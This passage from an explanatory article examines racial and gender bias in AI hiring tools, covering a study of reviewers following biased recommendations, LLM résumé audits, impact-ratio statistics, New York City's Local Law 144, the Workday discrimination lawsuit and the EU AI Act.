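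| Moderate, favoring non-white | 26.3% → 25.0% | 23.5% → 22.7% |
| Severe, favoring white | 100% → 90.4% | 100% → 84.8% |
| Severe, favoring non-white | 0% → 9.3% | 0% → 13.8% |

Participants followed the software in both directions. They departed from it significantly only when the bias was severe, and even then not by much.

The 90.4% is the share of participants who chose two white candidates, not the share of interviews that went to white candidates. Participants had to choose three of the four qualified candidates, so at least one white and one non-white candidate always got an interview. If a share *p* of participants choose two white candidates, each white candidate's chance of an interview is (1 + *p*)/2 and each non-white candidate's is 1 − *p*/2, a gap of *p* − ½. With *p* at 90.4%, the chances are 95.2% and 54.8%, a gap of about 40 percentage points favoring white candidates, where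 the largest possible gap was 50.

Wilson and colleagues conclude that people treated the groups equally when they had no recommendations. That is reasonable for the high-status jobs, but for the low-status jobs the gap was 8.6 points in favor of non-white candidates. Results for the low-status jobs differed by 12 points between having no recommendations and having balanced ones, which was also not significant. The cells in the table average fewer than 130 rounds each, so the study could easily miss a modest preference.

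The candidates were also similar in quality, and a reviewer who sees little difference between two people may sensibly let a recommendation break the tie. The experiment doesn't show that reviewers would pass over a much stronger candidate on the software's advice, because the software never recommended the only clearly weaker candidate. But a model's bias changes the most decisions in close cases, and here the reviewers corrected very little of it.

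There is only weak evidence that training in unconscious bias would fix this. Wilson and colleagues had some participants take an Implicit Association Test, which many companies use in such training, before screening résumés. They report that this raised the selection of candidates who didn't fit the stereotype for the job by 13%. The test's effect differed significantly between high-status and low-status jobs, but none of the individual comparisons was significant.

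### Why the final gap can be larger or smaller than the model's

Suppose a program recommends 50% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants with the same qualifications. A reviewer interviews 80% of the people it recommends and 20% of the rest. White applicants then get interviews 50% of the time (0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 20%) and Black applicants 44% of the time (0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 20%). The reviewer has reduced a 10-point gap to 6 points simply by not always following the program.

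If the reviewer also has a preference of their own, the result can go either way:

| Reviewer | White applicants interviewed | Black applicants interviewed | Final gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference | 50% | 44% | 6 points, favoring white |
| 10 points less likely to interview any Black applicant | 50% | 34% | 16 points, favoring white |
| 10 points more likely to interview any Black applicant | 50% | 54% | 4 points, favoring Black |

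In all three cases,

final gap = *a* × (model's gap) + *b*,

where *a* is how much a recommendation raises the chance of an interview (here 0.6) and *b* is the reviewer's own preference for white applicants.

A test of the model alone can therefore show a bias in the opposite direction from the bias in the final decisions. Most of the newer models in the fourteen-model résumé audit slightly favored Black names, while American employers have favored white ones. If a model favors Black applicants by 1 point, the reviewer favors white applicants by 2 points and *a* is 0.6, the final gap is 1.4 points in favor of white applicants. An employer could measure the final gap by sending matched applications through the whole process, with different reviewers for the two versions so that nobody sees both.

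### Two measurements of the same teaching applications

Employers who already use a system can also look at how real applicants fared. The usual measure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. As a rule of thumb, the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission treats a ratio below four-fifths as a warning sign.

Suppose a program advances 40 of 100 white applicants and 15 of 50 Black applicants. The rates are 40% and 30%, so the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.75, below the four-fifths threshold. If just two more Black applicants had advanced, the ratio would have been 0.85.

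The standard error shows how little these numbers establish. For the logarithm of the ratio, it is approximately

√[(1 − *p*₁)/*x*₁ + (1 − *p*₂)/*x*₂],

where *p* is each group's selection rate and *x* is the number of people selected. Here that is √(0.7/15 + 0.6/40), or about 0.25, which gives a 95% confidence interval from 0.46 to 1.22. The program might be selecting Black applicants at less than half the white rate, or slightly more often. With ten times as many applicants and the same rates, the interval would be 0.64 to 0.87. That rules out equal selection rates, but it still doesn't show which side of four-fifths the true ratio is on.

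Gaebler, Goel and colleagues encountered this problem with real data in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*. They obtained applications for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district and used the 801 that included both a résumé and a video interview. GPT-3.5 read each résumé and interview transcript and gave a hiring recommendation from 1 to 5. As far as the researchers knew, the district itself did not use such software.

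They calculated impact ratios three times, counting applicants as selected if they scored at least 3, at least 4, or 5. At the highest cutoff, the model selected Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones, and women more often than men. At the middle cutoff, it selected white applicants more often, and men and women about equally. At the lowest cutoff, it selected all the groups at similar rates. The estimates at the higher cutoffs were too imprecise to support a firm conclusion.

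A rough calculation shows why. About 360 of the applicants were Black and 312 were white. If a quarter of each group got the top score, chance alone could produce a ratio from about 0.77 to 1.30. For the 80 or so Hispanic applicants, the range would be about 0.65 to 1.53.

Even a precise ratio wouldn't have shown whether the model was biased, because one group of applicants may have been better qualified. To separate bias from differences in qualifications, Gaebler and colleagues ran a correspondence test. They made eight versions of every application, one for each combination of four races and two genders, by changing names, pronouns and other signs of identity. They gave these to eight models available in early 2024, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet.

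The models generally rated women somewhat higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants somewhat higher than white ones, by at most about 0.2 standard deviations. Mistral's two models showed smaller racial differences. The pattern persisted in GPT-3.5 when the researchers reworded the instructions, used only résumés, or replaced the district with a mostly white one in West Virginia. These models are several generations old, but the difference between the two methods doesn't depend on their age.

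The swaps are more precise because they compare each application with itself, so most of the variation between applicants cancels out. If the ratings of an application's two versions have a correlation of 0.9, the average difference over 801 pairs has a standard error of about 0.016 standard deviations, about a fifth of the 0.077 for the comparison between real Black and white applicants.

The two methods can also give different results without either being wrong. At the middle cutoff, GPT-3.5 selected white applicants more often, although the swaps favored non-white ones. The difference may be due to chance, or the white applicants' materials may have scored slightly higher for reasons unrelated to their names.

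### What New York City makes employers calculate

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires the first kind of measurement from employers who use software to substantially assist or replace human judgment in hiring or promotion. According to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), guidance from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, these employers must have an independent auditor examine the software every year and must publish a summary of the results.

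The auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women. For software that produces scores, the auditor can instead use scoring rates, which the city's rules define as the share of each group that scores above the median. The data must normally come from the software's actual use, and the auditor may not guess anyone's race or gender. If too little of this data exists, the auditor may use test data, but DCWP's only requirement for test data is an explanation of their source.

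The law sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer whose software has a ratio of 0.5 can publish that figure and keep using the software, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

Some of the permitted calculations can also hide a problem:

- **The median.** Suppose scores in two equally large groups follow normal distributions whose averages are 0.2 standard deviations apart. About 54% of one group and 46% of the other will score above the overall median, a ratio of 0.85. If the employer interviews only the top 5%, the rates are about 6% and 4%, and the ratio falls to 0.66.
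- **Pooled data.** Several employers may combine their data, even if they hire for different jobs. If one advances 50% of men and 25% of women while another does the reverse, with equal numbers of applicants, the combined ratio is a perfect 1.

*Null Compliance* (2024) calls these audits disparate impact studies, because they measure only that kind of bias, and only by race and gender. A matched-pair test measures disparate treatment. Suppose a program would advance 60% of Black applicants if it ignored names, but a penalty for Black names lowers that rate to 50%, the same as the white rate. The published impact ratio would be 1, while a matched-pair test would show a gap of 10 points.

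Thomas Zollo and colleagues argued in 2025 that this kind of mismatch extends to generative AI more broadly. They argued that the usual bias tests fit the aims of discrimination law so poorly that a system can appear fair in testing and still discriminate in use.

Compliance with Local Law 144 has been poor as well. In the first six months, employers published only nineteen audits linked to it, according to a count that Gaebler and colleagues cite. This count doesn't show how many employers broke the law, because they decide for themselves whether the law covers them.

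In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and identified one case of noncompliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems. They also made test calls about hiring software to the city's hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. DCWP agreed to carry out most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

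Even with better enforcement, the law would cover only some uses of hiring software. DLA Piper notes that under the city's rules, software substantially assists a decision only if the employer relies on it exclusively, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule human judgment. A company whose recruiters read every résumé might reasonably think it is exempt. But participants in Wilson and colleagues' study also read the résumés and made the final choice, and their choices still shifted with the software's recommendations.

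### The case against Workday

The best-known American lawsuit over hiring software is against Workday, whose products more than 11,500 organizations use. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, sued in February 2023 after companies that used Workday's tools rejected him more than 100 times. Some rejections came within hours, and he took this as a sign that they were automated. The plaintiffs argue that his résumé could have indicated his race because it lists Morehouse College, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). Morehouse is one of the historically Black colleges that Karvonen and Marks used as cues for race.

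Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate but let the disparate-impact claims proceed. In May 2025, her *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* allowed other applicants over forty to join the age claim, and more than 15,000 have done so.

On June 22, 2026, Lin ruled on which of the plaintiffs' newer claims could continue. The lawyers Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, describe four results:

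- The plaintiffs can sue under California's employment discrimination law, because they allege that Workday designed and ran the tools from its headquarters there. HR Dive, a trade publication, notes that this applies even to plaintiffs who live elsewhere.
- One plaintiff can pursue a disability claim based on proxies such as medical leave.
- Another plaintiff can't add a claim of bias against Asian Americans, because she had not asked permission to add it.
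- The plaintiffs can't argue that Workday is liable as an employer for using these procedures to hire its own staff, for a similar reason.

The ruling did not decide whether the software discriminates. Gao and colleagues describe the ruling as requiring Workday to face class-action claims, but Lin has not yet decided whether the plaintiffs may sue as a class. The plaintiffs asked to do so in September 2026, on behalf of groups that include Black applicants and women. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that Workday opposed the request on November 10 and also asked Lin to break up the age group. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

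### What each side could take from a stress test

The audits of general-purpose language models are weak evidence for either side, because none tested Workday's products. The lawsuit concerns three features. Candidate Skills Match compares a résumé with a job posting, Spotlight measures how well an application fits, and Fetch suggests past applicants to recruiters. Workday says that two companies built them and that each customer chooses whether to turn them on and how to configure them.

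A matched-pair test of these features could help the plaintiffs show causation. Workday points out that the plaintiffs' own expert declined to give an opinion on causation. If Candidate Skills Match scored the same résumé lower when it listed Morehouse instead of a comparable mostly white college, the plaintiffs would have identified a specific way the software could disadvantage Black applicants. They would still need data on real applicants to show how many it affected.

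Mobley's rejections are much weaker evidence. An applicant with a 2% chance at each job would get 100 rejections in a row about 13% of the time. Workday's customers received more than 356 million applications in 2024 and made about 27 million offers, according to figures that BIN 1230 attributes to the plaintiffs. With so many applications, some qualified people will have long runs of rejections even if the software is fair.

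Workday could use a null result to support its statement that the software looks only at qualifications. That would not rebut the disparate-impact claim, though, since a program can ignore names and still penalize medical leave or gaps in employment. And if Workday is right that results differ too much between customers for applicants to sue together, a null result for one configuration is weak evidence about the others. A similar gap across many configurations would give the plaintiffs a strong reason to argue that the applicants should be treated as a group.

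Age bias is harder to test for. According to Bot Mutiny, Workday says the data the plaintiffs obtained don't include applicants' ages. A tester could put an earlier graduation year on a résumé, but would then have to add work experience or leave the extra years unexplained, and either might legitimately affect the score.

Workday also says the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. This comparison makes sense because a disparity caused by the feature should be larger at employers that use it. But reports from people who were nearly always rejected can't reveal much of a difference. It would be better to compare the gaps between groups of applicants at the two sets of employers.

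Workday has tested its software for bias, but the plaintiffs can't see the data. In May 2026, a magistrate judge ruled that attorney-client privilege protects it, because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. In *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, Maatman, Brown and Underwood therefore advise other companies to put lawyers in charge of their testing. The judge also refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data.

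Workday told HR Dive that it rigorously tests its products to confirm that they don't harm protected groups. Outsiders can't evaluate that claim without knowing which cases the company tested, how close those cases were to the cutoff, and how small a gap between groups the tests could detect. The ruling also gives companies a reason to keep such details private, even when the results are good.

### Recruitment software under the EU AI Act

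The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for recruitment software that apply without a lawsuit. Gao and colleagues note that the Act classes these systems as high-risk, so they need a conformity assessment (a check that they meet the Act's requirements) and continued monitoring. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for these duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

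The Act also requires human oversight, and the people responsible for it must be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Wilson and colleagues' results suggest that skepticism alone may not protect applicants. Even participants who called the recommendations poor were about 45 percentage points less likely to favor white candidates for high-status jobs when the software recommended only non-white ones. This analysis was exploratory, and participants gave their opinion of the software only after making their choices. A company that relies on human oversight could test it by occasionally giving reviewers invented applications with deliberately biased recommendations and counting how many they overrule.
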